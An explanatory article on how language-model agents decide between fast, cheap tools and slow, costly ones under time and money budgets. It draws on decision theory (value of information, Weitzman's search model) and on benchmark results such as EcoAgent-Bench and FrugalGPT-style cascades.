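# How language-model agents choose between fast and slow tools under time and cost budgets

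## Fast tools, slow tools and budgets

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model works on a task in steps, calling outside tools such as a search engine and reading their results before it answers. An agent can often get the same information from either a fast, cheap tool that is sometimes wrong or a slow tool that takes longer or costs more but is usually right. Researchers began testing how well agents choose between the two mainly in 2025 and 2026.

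Suppose a user asks an agent when a bridge reopened after repairs. A keyword search returns a list of headlines in perhaps a second, but the top result may be a notice from before the work began that gives only the planned date. The agent could instead pass the question to a deep-research tool, which plans a series of searches, reads the pages and writes a report. According to the developer guide to Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, most tasks should finish within 20 minutes, the limit is 60 minutes, and a typical query takes about 80 searches and costs 1 to 3 dollars. The slow tool could also be a larger language model, a detailed simulation or a human expert.

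### How an agent works, and what it can know of a tool

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then writes either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a request to call a tool. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The model may make hundreds of calls before the loop ends.

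Every tool result stays in the prompt, and the model reads it again at each later step, which adds to the cost, although caching makes the repeated part cheaper. Wall-clock time, the real time that passes, includes both the model's writing and the tools' running. The model does not experience the wait for a tool. A result arrives as the next stretch of text whether it took one second or ten minutes, and unless the harness adds a time stamp, the text may not indicate how long it took.

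Before an agent first calls a tool, all it has is the tool's definition. In Codex, this consists of a name, a description and the parameters the tool accepts. The Codex shell tool has a timeout parameter that lets the model limit how long a command runs, but the definition doesn't include an estimate of how long the command will take. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, adds a display title, icons, an output format and optional annotations. A post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the four standard hints for these annotations: whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether it is safe to call twice with the same input, and whether it reaches outside a closed system. The protocol has no standard field for price, latency (the time between calling a tool and getting its result) or error rate.

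Developers can write "takes about ten minutes" in a tool's description, but descriptions vary in quality, and their wording affects which tools agents choose. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of 10,831 servers that offer tools through the protocol, found widespread deficiencies in their descriptions. When several servers offered equivalent functions, those with well-written descriptions were up to 260% more likely to be selected. An agent may therefore choose a tool more for the wording of its description than for its merits. Experimenters who want to study the choice itself usually put the missing facts into the prompt. The sample prompt in *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (2026), for instance, includes the current step and the number of calls to the larger model that the agent is allowed, has used and has left.

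### Three forms of scarcity

A *hard budget* is a limit on time, money or calls beyond which the run fails. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, give a strict version in which the agent may call each tool *i* at most *b<sub>i</sub>* times per question. The aim is to answer as many questions correctly as possible, with no credit for unused calls.

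A *priced cost* has no such limit. Each call or second lowers the score, so a correct answer earns *R* − *λC*, where *R* is the reward, *C* the total cost and *λ* a weight that converts cost into units of reward. The price can cover several things at once, and *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) lists fees, delay and the burden on the user, who may have to answer the agent's questions.

In a *race*, conditions change while the agent works, and a late answer loses value. The loss can be gradual, as in *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which simulates trading where an agent's price advantage shrinks linearly with its response time. It can also be sudden. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) simulates a laboratory where the system rejects a sample if the model's verdict misses the deadline. When an answer misses this kind of deadline, a default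 action goes ahead, whereas exceeding a hard time budget makes the run fail. The loss from lateness is therefore only the improvement the answer would have made on the default, which is zero if the model was going to reject the sample anyway.

Most commercial agents don't seem to need to respond in real time. According to *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), teams that deploy agents most often set the maximum response time in minutes, and only 5 of 20 detailed case studies involved agents that had to respond in real time. Many of these teams compare the agent with a colleague who would take hours to do the same work.

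The best tool can depend on the form of scarcity. The earlier bridge question can illustrate this with invented numbers and one extra tool between the fast and slow ones, a web search that also reads the pages it finds. The agent makes one call, and a right answer is worth 5 dollars.

| Tool | Time | Price (dollars) | Chance of a right answer | Hard budget of 3 dollars: chance of success | Priced cost: expected value minus price | Race: expected value if worth falls evenly to zero over 60 seconds |
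|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 1 second | 0.01 | 60% | 60% | 2.99 | **2.95** |
| Web search with reading | 30 seconds | 0.10 | 80% | 80% | **3.90** | 2.00 |
| Deep research | 10 minutes | 2.00 | 95% | **95%** | 2.75 | 0 |

Under the hard budget, the agent can afford all three tools and gains nothing by saving money, so it should choose the most accurate one. When it has to pay for what it uses, deep research isn't worth the price, because raising accuracy from 80% to 95% adds 75 cents of expected value but costs 1.90 dollars more. In the race, where the table ignores fees, the keyword search is the best choice even though it is wrong four times in ten.

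If the same hard budget of 3 dollars has to cover ten such questions, the agent can afford deep research once and web searches for the other nine. It should save the deep research call for the question on which web search is most likely to fail. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent that overspends early, or keeps repeating unreliable cheap calls, may be unable to finish the remaining subtasks, even though each step looked reasonable when the agent took it.

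Real tasks mix these forms. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with priced tools, and its scoring rule includes both a charge for every action and a cap on the total.

### Four decisions under one name

"Choosing a tool" covers at least four decisions, and an agent can be good at one and poor at another.

The agent has to decide whether to call a tool at all. In *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?*, Ghoshal and Al-Bustami (2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on questions about historical events. It answered 47.5% correctly without tools, in about 8 seconds each, and 67.5% with planning and tools, in about 317 seconds, roughly forty times as long. On another task, writing persuasive replies to posts on a Reddit debating forum, tools added a lot of delay and no consistent gain. The accuracy figures average only two sets of 20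 questions, so the gain comes to eight questions, and the researchers had also used one of the sets for tuning. The persuasion score measured word overlap with human replies, which is a rough stand-in for persuasiveness. Still, the results suggest that the extra time helps on some tasks and not on others, and the agent has to tell them apart before it uses any of its budget.

In the same experiments, searching a structured database of facts gave the highest accuracy but took the longest, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did best with a plain search of Wikipedia. A tool that can give more accurate results may still be a worse choice for a model that has trouble using it.

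*Escalation* means moving from the fast tool to the slow one. An agent choosing its first tool has to guess how hard the question is, but an agent deciding whether to escalate already has the fast tool's result and must judge whether it is right. For example, it might notice that the article about the bridge predates the repairs. By then it has already spent part of its budget on the fast call.

The final choice is the *stopping decision*, whether to answer or abstain now instead of making another call. It is easy to overlook because the loop has no separate step for it; the model stops by writing an answer. Liu and colleagues allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 100 searches per question on a set of hard web-research problems. It made about 14 on average and got 12.6% of the answers right. The researchers report that agents quit because they judged an answer sufficient or judged themselves stuck,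 unaware of how many calls they had left. The search limit clearly did not hold the model back, though more searching would not necessarily have solved the remaining problems.

A final score doesn't show why an agent chose the tools it did. An agent that never uses deep research may have judged it unnecessary, mistaken a poor search result for a good one, or given up, and each fault would need a different fix.

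### Why accuracy and average cost mislead

An agent can score well without exercising any judgement if it always calls the slow tool and most questions in the test need it. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with simple scripts. One script that always escalates passed all 222 tasks in the groups where the budget leaves room for the expensive option, and none of the 82 where the right course is to use cheap evidence or to abstain. Its overall score was 73.0%, which is the larger group's share of the test. A similar script scored 76.3% overall and 12.2% on the 82. Both scripts had access to the correct answers, so their scores are not comparable with those of real models.

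Low spending is not a reliable sign of good judgement either, because an agent can spend little by giving up. Of the three models that Wu and colleagues tested with directly priced tools, GPT-5.4 spent the least, averaging 97 price units per task against 207 for Claude Sonnet. But it succeeded on only 3.9% of tasks, compared with 24.0% for Sonnet. That works out to roughly 2,500 units per success for GPT-5.4 and 860 for Sonnet.

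Reporting quality and speed side by side may not fix the problem when answers have a deadline, because the slow answers may be the valuable ones. Barazandeh and colleagues give an example in which a model's answers improve on the default action by 0.2 on average, and half of them arrive on time. Multiplying the two suggests a benefit of 0.1 per decision. But if the model takes longest on the cases where its answers help most, the on-time answers might be worth 0.05 each and the late ones 0.35, so the real benefit would be 0.025. They found this pattern with Claude Haiku 5.5 on synthetic laboratory decisions. With 2.1 seconds allowed, the late answers from its reasoning mode were worth about five times as much as those that arrived on time.

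A test of how well an agent chooses between fast and slow tools needs to include both tasks where the slow tool is worth the extra time or money and tasks where it isn't, and to report the results for each group separately. It also has to score the action that took effect.

### History

The first well-known tool-using language models date from 2022 and 2023. ReAct had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as searches, and Toolformer trained a model to decide when to call a tool and how to use the result. Both were designed to improve answers. Related work on choosing which of several models should handle a query also considered cost. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, compared 12 commercial models whose prices differed by up to a factor of a hundred, and built a *cascade*, which tries a cheap model first and moves to a more expensive one if needed. For a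 set of financial headlines, the cascade tried GPT-J, then J1-Large, then GPT-4. A small separate model scored each answer for reliability; the system accepted GPT-J's answer if the score exceeded 0.96, J1-Large's if it exceeded 0.37, and otherwise used GPT-4. This cut the cost by 80% compared with GPT-4 alone and raised accuracy by 1.5%. These results depend on how well the scorer can tell good answers from bad. As *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes, a checker that accepts most answers without being able to tell the difference costs just as little but gives worse results.

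In FrugalGPT a separate scorer decided when to escalate, and the budget limited the average cost over all queries, so a single hard query could cost far more than the average. Later systems moved some of this judgement into the models. AutoMix had a model check its own answers, and SATER, which *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes, trained models to reject a query when their confidence was low. Strict limits were still hard to meet because, as *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) observes, small models often fail on complex tasks, which then incur the full price of the large model. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues argued that evaluations of agents should measure cost as well as accuracy. Later tests, including CostBench in 2025 and EcoAgent-Bench in 2026, made cost part of the task itself. In these the agent sees the prices, plans over many steps,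 and must decide when to escalate without a separate scorer.

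## What a sensible choice would look like

To judge whether an agent escalated too late or stopped too soon, a researcher needs some account of what it should have done. Economists and decision theorists worked out much of that account decades before language models, while studying problems such as job hunting and industrial research.

### The value of information

The central idea is the *value of information*, which Ronald Howard set out in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. It is the expected gain in the final result from one more piece of evidence, before its cost is subtracted. If an agent chooses an action *a* with payoff *U*, and a tool would return some result *y*, then

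value of information = E<sub>*y*</sub>[max<sub>*a*</sub> E(*U* | *a*, *y*)] − max<sub>*a*</sub> E(*U* | *a*).

The first term is the average payoff if the agent sees the result and then takes the best action. The second is the highest average payoff it can expect by acting now. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two other measures for people who care about risk: the gain in expected utility and the most they should pay for the information. Tests of agents mostly measure the number of right answers or the average reward, so the simpler measure is enough here.

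Suppose an agent is 70% sure of an answer and can consult a slow tool that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to its own. If the two disagree, the agent should use the tool's answer, so consulting it raises the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points. If the agent is already 97% sure, it should keep its own answer even when the tool disagrees. Consulting the tool then has no value, because the result cannot change what the agent does.

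The resulting rule is to gather evidence while its expected gain is worth more than the time and money spent on it. An agent that applies this rule only to the next call can stop too early, because several weak pieces of evidence may be worth gathering together when none is worth gathering alone. Suppose the agent is 70% sure of a yes-or-no answer and has a tool that is right 60% of the time, with independent errors on each call. The agent's answer remains more likely right than wrong after one or two contrary results, but not after three. A single call therefore has no value by itself, but a plan of three calls raises the chance of a right answer from 70% to 72%.

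### Ten questions in 300 seconds

When tool calls have set prices, the agent can look up the cost of each call, but under a hard time budget it has to consider what else it could do with the same seconds. Suppose an agent has 300 seconds to answer ten questions. Its fast tool takes 10 seconds and is right 70% of the time, its slow tool takes 60 seconds and is right 95% of the time, and an unanswered question scores nothing.

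| Plan | Seconds used | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast tool on all ten | 100 | 7.0 |
| Slow tool until time runs out (five questions) | 300 | 4.75 |
| Slow tool on four, fast tool on six | 300 | 8.0 |
| Fast tool on all ten, then slow tool on three picked at random | 280 | 7.75 |
| Fast tool on all ten, then slow tool on exactly the three wrong ones | 280 | 9.85 |

Replacing a fast call with a slow one takes 50 more seconds and adds 0.25 right answers. Using only the fast tool leaves 200 seconds unused. That is enough for four replacements, which bring the total to 8.0 right answers. An agent cannot do better if it must assign one tool to each question and cannot tell the ten questions apart.

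The last two plans spend time on fast calls whose results the agent then replaces, so they have room for only three slow calls. But the agent sees ten answers before it decides which ones to recheck with the slow tool. If a fraction *q* of the three answers it rechecks are wrong, its expected total is 6.85 + 3*q*. If it picks the three at random, *q* is 0.3 and the expected total is 7.75, slightly worse than the fixed split. Rechecking does better than the fixed split when *q* is above about 0.38, so the agent needs only a modest ability to spot its own errors. At *q* = 0.6, it expects 8.65 right answers.

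Calculating the budget correctly therefore gains one answer over using the fast tool throughout, and identifying the doubtful answers can gain nearly two more.

The 9.85 is somewhat too high because it is calculated as if the fast tool always got exactly three answers wrong, which is only the average. Sometimes it gets five wrong and the agent doesn't have time to fix them all, while the time left over when it gets only one wrong goes unused. Over many batches, an agent that always spotted its errors would average about 9.3. The 9.85 also depends on the slow tool doing as well on the questions the fast tool failed as on the rest. If all of the slow tool's errors fell on those harder questions, it would get 83% of them right, and the total would drop to 9.5.

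Even with these corrections, the last row is a *hindsight optimum*, because it uses outcomes that the agent may have had no way to know. An *optimal policy* earns the most on average given what the agent can know. For an agent that cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, the best entry in the table is 8.0. An experimenter who scores such an agent against 9.85 will mistake its lack of knowledge for bad judgement.

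### Which tool to try first

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, studied the order in which to try uncertain options. In his model, Pandora faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown reward. She knows how likely each reward is, what each box costs to open and how long it takes to open. She can stop at any point and keep only the best reward she has found.

His solution gives each box one number, its *reservation price*. Imagine that Pandora already holds a sure reward *z* and may open only this box. The reservation price is the *z* at which she doesn't mind whether she opens it. If opening takes no time, it solves

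*c* = E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)],

where *c* is the cost and *x* the unknown reward. The right-hand side is the value of the information in the box to someone who already has *z*. Pandora should open boxes in order of reservation price, highest first, and stop once her best reward exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Since each number depends on one box alone, she doesn't have to plan through all the possible sequences.

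The best option to try first may not be the one worth most on its own. In Weitzman's example, a research department has two ways to cut costs and will use at most one. Project alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Project omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At 10% interest per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Even so, the department should develop omega first, which gives an expected value of 56.3 against 55.9 for starting with alpha. Omega also has the higher reservation price, about 58 against 56 for alpha. Starting with omega is better because the department can avoid the cost of alpha if omega succeeds and can still develop alpha if it fails.

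When every box contains either the same prize or nothing, the rule is simply to open the box with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. In the ten-question example, that ratio is 0.07 per second for the fast tool and 0.016 for the slow one, so the agent should try the fast tool first and use the slow one only after a failure. This takes an average of 28 seconds per question, compared with 60.5 in the opposite order.

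This is the basic argument for cascades such as FrugalGPT, and it depends on Pandora seeing what is in the box. An agent that runs code against a good set of tests can similarly see whether the code failed, but an agent that reads a headline about the bridge can't easily tell a planned reopening date from an actual one.

Weitzman also listed conditions under which his rule fails, and agents often meet them. If the research department could take on only one project, it should choose alpha, even though it should start with omega when it can do both. He compared a binding time limit to this restriction and suggested that a high discount rate would capture some of the effect. The rule also fails when the rewards are correlated, because opening one box then reveals something about the others. He expected no simple rule for this situation except in the most elementary cases. Tools that draw on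 the same web pages have correlated rewards, so if a search finds nothing about the bridge, deep research is also less likely to succeed.

### When the agent can answer without looking

*Pandoras box*, a later economics paper on the same model, points out that the model also assumes Pandora can't take a box without first inspecting it. A language model, however, can always answer without checking. *Calibrate-Then-Act* includes two decision problems that allow this. In both, a right answer is worth 1 if the agent gives it immediately, γ after one check, γ² after two, and so on, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1.

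In the first problem, the agent can answer a factual question from memory or retrieve a document first. Answering now earns *p*<sub>direct</sub>, the chance that the model is right without help. Retrieving earns γ × *p*<sub>retrieval</sub>, the chance that it is right with the document, reduced by the discount. So the agent should retrieve when

γ × *p*<sub>retrieval</sub> ≥ *p*<sub>direct</sub>.

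This is the value-of-information rule in another form. It can be rearranged as *p*<sub>retrieval</sub> − *p*<sub>direct</sub> ≥ (1 − γ) × *p*<sub>retrieval</sub>, where the left side is the gain in accuracy and the right side is the expected reward lost to delay. If retrieval gives 90% accuracy and γ is 0.8, the agent should retrieve whenever its chance of answering correctly from memory is 72% or less. The correct action can therefore differ between two questions even when the tool and its delay are the same.

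The second problem is a variant of Pandora's box in which exactly one of several boxes contains a prize of 1. The agent knows each box's probability of containing the prize. At each step it can check a box, which multiplies the eventual reward by γ, or guess and finish. With two boxes, one check always reveals where the prize is, because if the checked box is empty, the prize is in the other one. Checking therefore earns γ for certain, while guessing earns *q* on average, where *q* is the probability of the likelier box. The agent should guess when *q* is greater than γ.

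*Calibrate-Then-Act* states this rule for any number of boxes, but it does not hold in general. With three equally likely boxes and γ = 0.4, each box has a 0.333 probability of holding the prize. That is below γ, so under the stated rule the agent should check a box. Guessing immediately earns 0.333 on average. If the agent checks a box first, it finds the prize one time in three, and otherwise it must guess between the other two. That earns 0.4 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2), or 0.267, so guessing immediately is better.

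The proof in the paper's appendix supports a different and correct rule. It compares *q* with

γ × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *V*<sub>rest</sub>),

where *V*<sub>rest</sub> is the most the agent can expect to earn from the remaining boxes if the first is empty, leaving aside the discount for the check it has just made. With two boxes *V*<sub>rest</sub> is 1, and the comparison reduces to *q* against γ. With more boxes it is usually below 1, because an empty box leaves the agent still unsure. A *q* above γ is then enough to justify guessing, but a *q* below γ doesn't show that checking is better.

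With *K* equally likely boxes, the stated rule has the agent check whenever γ exceeds 1/*K*, but under the correct recursion checking is worthwhile only when γ exceeds one half, regardless of *K*. With ten boxes, the stated rule therefore gives the wrong action for every γ between 0.1 and 0.5. The paper's algorithm for computing the optimal policy uses the correct recursion, so the mistake is in the verbal summary and does not affect comparisons with the algorithm's choices. It would affect any prompt or scoring script that used the stated rule.

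### Several unreliable models

In the box problem a check is always right, but many real checks are second opinions from another fallible model. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for yes-or-no questions. Each model has a price, an average delay and separate accuracies for questions whose true answer is yes and those whose true answer is no. The agent queries models one at a time, updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and stops when the chance of error falls below a chosen limit. The aim is to reach that limit with the lowest total of fees and waiting costs.

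Each reply shifts the log-odds of "yes" by a fixed amount that depends on the model. A reply from a model that is right 95% of the time shifts them by ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.9, while one from a model that is right 70% of the time shifts them by about 0.85. The useful measure of a model is the time or money it takes to move the log-odds a given distance toward the correct answer.

This measure reverses the order that Pandora's rule gave for the earlier tools. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, both answers are equally likely at the start, and the agent wants to be 99% sure. It needs about 15 fast calls on average, or 148 seconds, because many of the replies cancel out. With the slow tool it needs a little over two calls, or 133 seconds. The fast tool is the better first choice when the agent can recognise a right answer, but the slow tool is slightly better when the agent has to build up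 confidence from replies it can't check.

Li and colleagues prove that an optimal policy may need every available model, because the best model to query can change as the evidence builds up. In the cases they construct, a yes is equally strong evidence from every model, but a no is stronger evidence from some models than from others. As the evidence moves towards yes, it takes a stronger no to end the run. The best choice at each step is the model whose no is just strong enough to end it, because models with a stronger no give that reply less often. Each model therefore becomes the best choice at some point. When the permitted error is very small, however, the agent can do nearly as well with two models, the most efficient one for confirming a yes and the most efficient one for confirming a no. It queries the first while the evidence leans towards yes and the second while it leans towards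 no. As the permitted error shrinks towards zero, the ratio of this policy's cost to that of the best possible policy approaches 1.

This is because, when the required confidence is high, the agent sends most of its queries after the evidence already points to the right answer, so it needs a model that is good at confirming that answer. A model that almost never outputs a false yes can confirm a yes efficiently, even if it misses many true ones. In an example with two models of equal price and speed, each good at confirming a different answer, the best single-model policy costs three times as much as using both. The factor rises to thirteen if the penalty for waiting grows with the square of the delay.

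Li and colleagues also compare step-by-step querying with a plan that fixes the number of calls in advance. When each reply carries little information, the permitted error is tiny and waiting carries no penalty, the best fixed plan costs four times as much as querying step by step. The plan must include enough calls to cover unlucky runs of replies, and the agent pays for all of them even when the first few replies would have been enough to decide.

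They also tried the two-model policy with 18 language models on the task of judging whether solutions to university mathematics problems were correct. With a penalty for waiting that grew linearly with time, the policy usually came within a few percent of a benchmark that could use all 18 models when the confidence requirement was strict, but the gap was larger when it was loose. They measured each model's accuracy on real problems but simulated the replies as independent draws, so the experiment did not test independence, which is the most doubtful assumption. If a model misreads a problem, it will often make the same mistake when asked again, and several models trained on similar text may share it, so extra replies are worth less than the theory implies.

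### The price of delay and of thinking

The agent's own deliberation also takes time. In their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald argued that an agent should go on computing only until the cost of doing so outweighs the expected improvement in its decision. Di Gioia (2026), in *Cognitive Friction*, applies this idea to tools that differ in latency and in the load they put on a shared network. Before each step, the controller gives every tool *a* a score,

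*U*(*a*) = *G*(*a*) − *k* × [*w* × (*C* + *L*(*a*)) + *b* × (*t* + *d*(*a*))].

*G* is the expected drop in entropy, a measure of how widely the agent's belief is spread over the possible answers. *C* is the current congestion, *L* the load the tool adds, *t* the elapsed time and *d* the tool's delay. The constants *k*, *w* and *b* set the penalties. The controller uses the tool with the highest score and stops when no score is above zero.

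In one of Di Gioia's two main simulations, the task is to identify a network attack. A quick scan takes 4 time steps, adds a load of 3 and has a listed gain of 0.40, while a full forensic analysis takes 60 steps, adds a load of 70 and has a listed gain of 1.30. With the weights Di Gioia chose for time and load, and no congestion at the start, the scan scores about 0.34 and the full analysis about 0.09, so the controller begins with the scan. Most of the penalty on the full analysis comes from its load. If the formula penalized only time, the scores would be 0.38 and 1.03, and the controller would begin with the full analysis.

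The other simulation involves a patient who has one of five deadly conditions and whose chance of survival falls over time. A blood test takes 5 steps and an MRI scan takes 45. Di Gioia compared the controller with a script that always requests the most informative test and ignores delay. Neither used a language model. Over 200 runs, the controller finished in 14.5 steps on average with patient viability at 93 out of 100, while the script took 114.5 steps and ended at 57. Both reached the right diagnosis every time. Giving the script a sensible stopping rule raised viability only to 60 because it still began with the MRI, so in this setting the choice of tool mattered far more than the choice of when to stop.

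Di Gioia designed the task so that both tools would always be right, so viability depends only on elapsed time and the fast tool is always the better choice. The result shows that ignoring delay hurts performance when a fast tool is good enough, but it doesn't test whether the controller would wait for a slow tool when waiting was worthwhile. A further, more demanding set of simulations used 5 to 20 tools of random speed and quality. In these, the controller first chose something other than the fastest tool in 76% to 90% of runs, and its lead over the script shrank to between 10 and 15 points.

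The formula also counts elapsed time against every new call, so the bar for continuing rises at each step. This makes sense if delay becomes more harmful as time passes. In the hospital simulation, delay becomes less harmful because viability decays exponentially, so a 5-step test loses fewer points late than early.

Di Gioia also tried the rule with a real language model, GPT-4.1, on 60 questions about an invented world described in 25 short documents. A right answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and retrieving documents lost 1. The controller could also decline to answer, for no points. Di Gioia presents the test as a demonstration that the rule can run around a real model, not as a performance comparison, but the controller averaged only 2.2 points per question, while a policy of always retrieving averaged 5.3.

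A rule that weighs uncertainty instead of payoff can lead to bad choices even when it is followed exactly. The controller compared the 1-point penalty for retrieval with the expected fall in entropy, which is not measured in points. Retrieval raised accuracy from zero to 82%, an improvement worth about 16 points per question, so the penalty should almost never have prevented it. But if entropy is in the same units as in the simulations, the controller could never retrieve when three of the model's first five answers agreed, because the starting entropy was already below 1. It skipped retrieval on 22 questions, and the always-retrieve policy's results suggest that retrieval would have produced the right answer to about 19 of them.

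The controller's estimates also took a lot of computation. To predict whether retrieval would help, it sampled five answers, retrieved the documents and sampled five more. It had therefore already done the retrieval it was trying to evaluate, and the score did not count this work. Russell and Wefald's argument applies to these estimates as much as to tool calls. When the fast tool takes a second, an agent can easily spend longer deciding whether to call it than the call would take.

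### What the agent has to estimate

All of these rules assume numbers that a working agent has to find for itself. Weitzman's Pandora knows the odds for every box. Li and colleagues treat each model's accuracy as known and suggest learning it from past cases of the same kind, which is reasonable for a company that checks thousands of similar transactions. An agent that encounters a new tool during a task has no past cases to learn from.

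An average error rate would not be enough. In the ten-question example, plans that relied only on averages earned at most 8.0, and plans that earned more used information about particular questions. The retrieval rule also requires the model's chance of being right on the question at hand. *Calibrate-Then-Act* estimates this from the model's stated confidence, corrected using questions with known answers.

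Models can be confidently wrong, and repeated sampling doesn't always reveal it. Di Gioia tested GPT-4.1 on 60 questions about an invented world, whose facts it could not have learned in training. On 5 of them, the model gave the same wrong answer five times in a row, so the controller classed the answer as certain and returned it without retrieving.

The estimates don't have to be precise, because an error matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. With the threshold at 72%, as in the earlier retrieval example, an agent that believes it has a 75% chance of being right will answer from memory. If its true chance is 70%, it loses 0.02 of expected reward. If its true chance is 30%, it loses 0.42. The largest losses come from strong overconfidence on questions the agent knows little about.

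Comparing an agent with an optimal policy is harder when the agent misjudges its own accuracy. If the experimenter computes the policy from the agent's true accuracy, an agent that reasons perfectly from a mistaken estimate will appear to reason badly. Using the agent's own estimate instead could let an overconfident agent score perfectly while getting most of its answers wrong.

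## Experiments that put a price on each tool

Some experimenters set a price for every tool and show the agent the prices, so the agent only has to judge how much each tool would help. The published experiments of this kind appear to cover only models released up to about the middle of 2026, so current models may do better than the scores below suggest.

### Questions that need an expensive tool and questions that don't

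Wu and colleagues released EcoAgent-Bench, a set of 304 tasks, in August 2026. Most of the tasks are adapted from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require facts from more than one document. Each task comes with a budget and a price list in abstract units. A local keyword search costs 18, reading a document 22, a broader web search 70, a deep-research agent 260 and a call to a human expert 520. To check that the design doesn't depend on these exact prices, the researchers multiplied or divided each one by random factors of up to two. None of the resulting price lists changed whether the intended course of action or the mistaken one cost more.

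The agent needs deep research in 115 of the tasks, while a cheap search is enough to find the answer in 72. In another 107, the agent already has all the evidence and chooses between a small model and a frontier model that costs eight times as much. The remaining 10 rest on a false premise, so the agent should look at the evidence and decline to answer.

One deep-research task is to find which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. The answer is Marvel, the budget is 480 units, and the local documents are not enough to answer it. A script that uses deep research spends 322 units to finish the task. GPT-5.4 ran a local search and a web search, spent 228 units and declined to answer. The 252 units it had left were too few for deep research, so its mistake was to continue with the other searches for too long.

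A task of the opposite kind is to find who introduced a certain 14th-century notation system. The budget is 90 units, and a local document contains the answer, John Kukuzelis. A script that uses only cheap tools answers correctly for 82 units. The deep-research script gives the same answer but fails because it spends 364.

For each deep-research task, Wu and colleagues confirmed that cheap search can't reach the source with the answer, that no document the cheap tools can return contains the answer, that deep research does reach the source, and that a script restricted to cheap tools fails where a script that escalates succeeds. For the choice between models, they treated the small model as sufficient if it was right three times out of three, and the frontier model as necessary if the small model failed all three times and the frontier model succeeded in most of its attempts.

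These checks cover the documents but not what a model remembers from training. A model might know without searching that the answer is Marvel, but to succeed, an agent generally has to open some evidence as well as answer correctly and stay within budget. The rule makes sense for a user who needs a source, but it counts a correct answer from memory as a failure, even though answering from memory uses the least budget.

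### The Econ score and the results

Wu and colleagues put the tasks that involve deep research or a choice of model in one group, Up, and those with a cheap answer or a false premise in another, Save. Their main score is

Econ = min(Up, Save),

the lower of the success rates in the two groups, so a policy of always escalating scores poorly.

| Agent or script | Up (222 tasks) | Save (82 tasks) | Econ | All tasks |
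|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 30% | 7% | 7.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 6% | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 5% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Script: cheap tools only | 24% | 34% | 23.9% | 26.6% |
| Script: budget-aware | 50% | 22% | 22.0% | 42.4% |
| Script: deep research first | 100% | 12% | 12.2% | 76.3% |

The three agents failed in different ways. On the 72 questions with a cheap answer, Sonnet went over budget 74% of the time and Gemini 99% of the time. GPT-5.4 spent little on these questions but often guessed from memory, and only 25% of its answers were right even without the evidence rule. On the 115 deep-research tasks, GPT-5.4 declined to answer 45 times and never used deep research. Gemini declined to answer 59% of all answerable questions.

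Some of the overspending may be slight. With a budget of 90, an agent that runs one web search and reads one document spends 92 and fails, while a local search and one document cost 40. An agent that mildly prefers web search would therefore fail nearly every task of this kind.

The differences in Econ are also too small to rank the agents. Sonnet's 7.3% is six tasks out of 82 and Gemini's 6.1% is five, and each agent attempted each task only once.

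### When the budget grows

Changing the budget while keeping the task the same is a better test of whether an agent uses its budget. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the 115 deep-research tasks with budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units. The deep-research route takes about 322 units, so it exceeds the lowest budget but fits within the other two. GPT-5.4 used deep research on 0, 1 and 3 tasks, respectively, from the lowest budget to the highest.

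This is weaker evidence than it seems that the budget had almost no effect on the model's choices, because GPT-5.4 made no tool call in 64% to 79% of these runs. In those runs it never saw the poor search results that would have given it a reason to escalate, so it had to decide whether to escalate in only about 24 to 41 runs at each budget. The model may have been saving money or relying on its memory, or something in the prompt or tool set-up may have led it to answer at once. One run per task at each budget is too few to tell these explanations apart.

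On the 72 questions that could be answered cheaply, all three agents spent more as the budget rose from 90 to 240 to 480. Gemini's average spending rose from 116 to 248 units. It used deep research on one question (1.4%) at each of the two lower budgets and on 14 (19.4%) at the highest. GPT-5.4 never used deep research on these questions, and Sonnet used it once.

Wu and colleagues describe this as a misdirected response to the budget, since cheap evidence was enough. But Gemini did respond to the limit, since it almost never tried to buy deep research at the two lower budgets, which could not cover its cost of 260. Whether the purchases at 480 were mistakes depends on whether spending is penalized or only capped. The success rates in the table treat the budget as a hard limit, so an unnecessary call within it does no harm. The call is wasteful only under the benchmark's formal utility rule,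 which also charges for spending. An agent that acts as if unspent money has no value may therefore be following the success criterion.

### What the low scores can support

The budget-aware script's results make it unclear how much the agents could have achieved. The script never overspent, and it could read the correct answer as soon as its plan reached a step that contained it, yet its Econ score was only 22%. The script restricted to cheap tools passed 34% of the Save group, where cheap evidence is supposed to suffice. Even someone who knew each task's group and picked the better script for that group would reach an Econ of only 34%.

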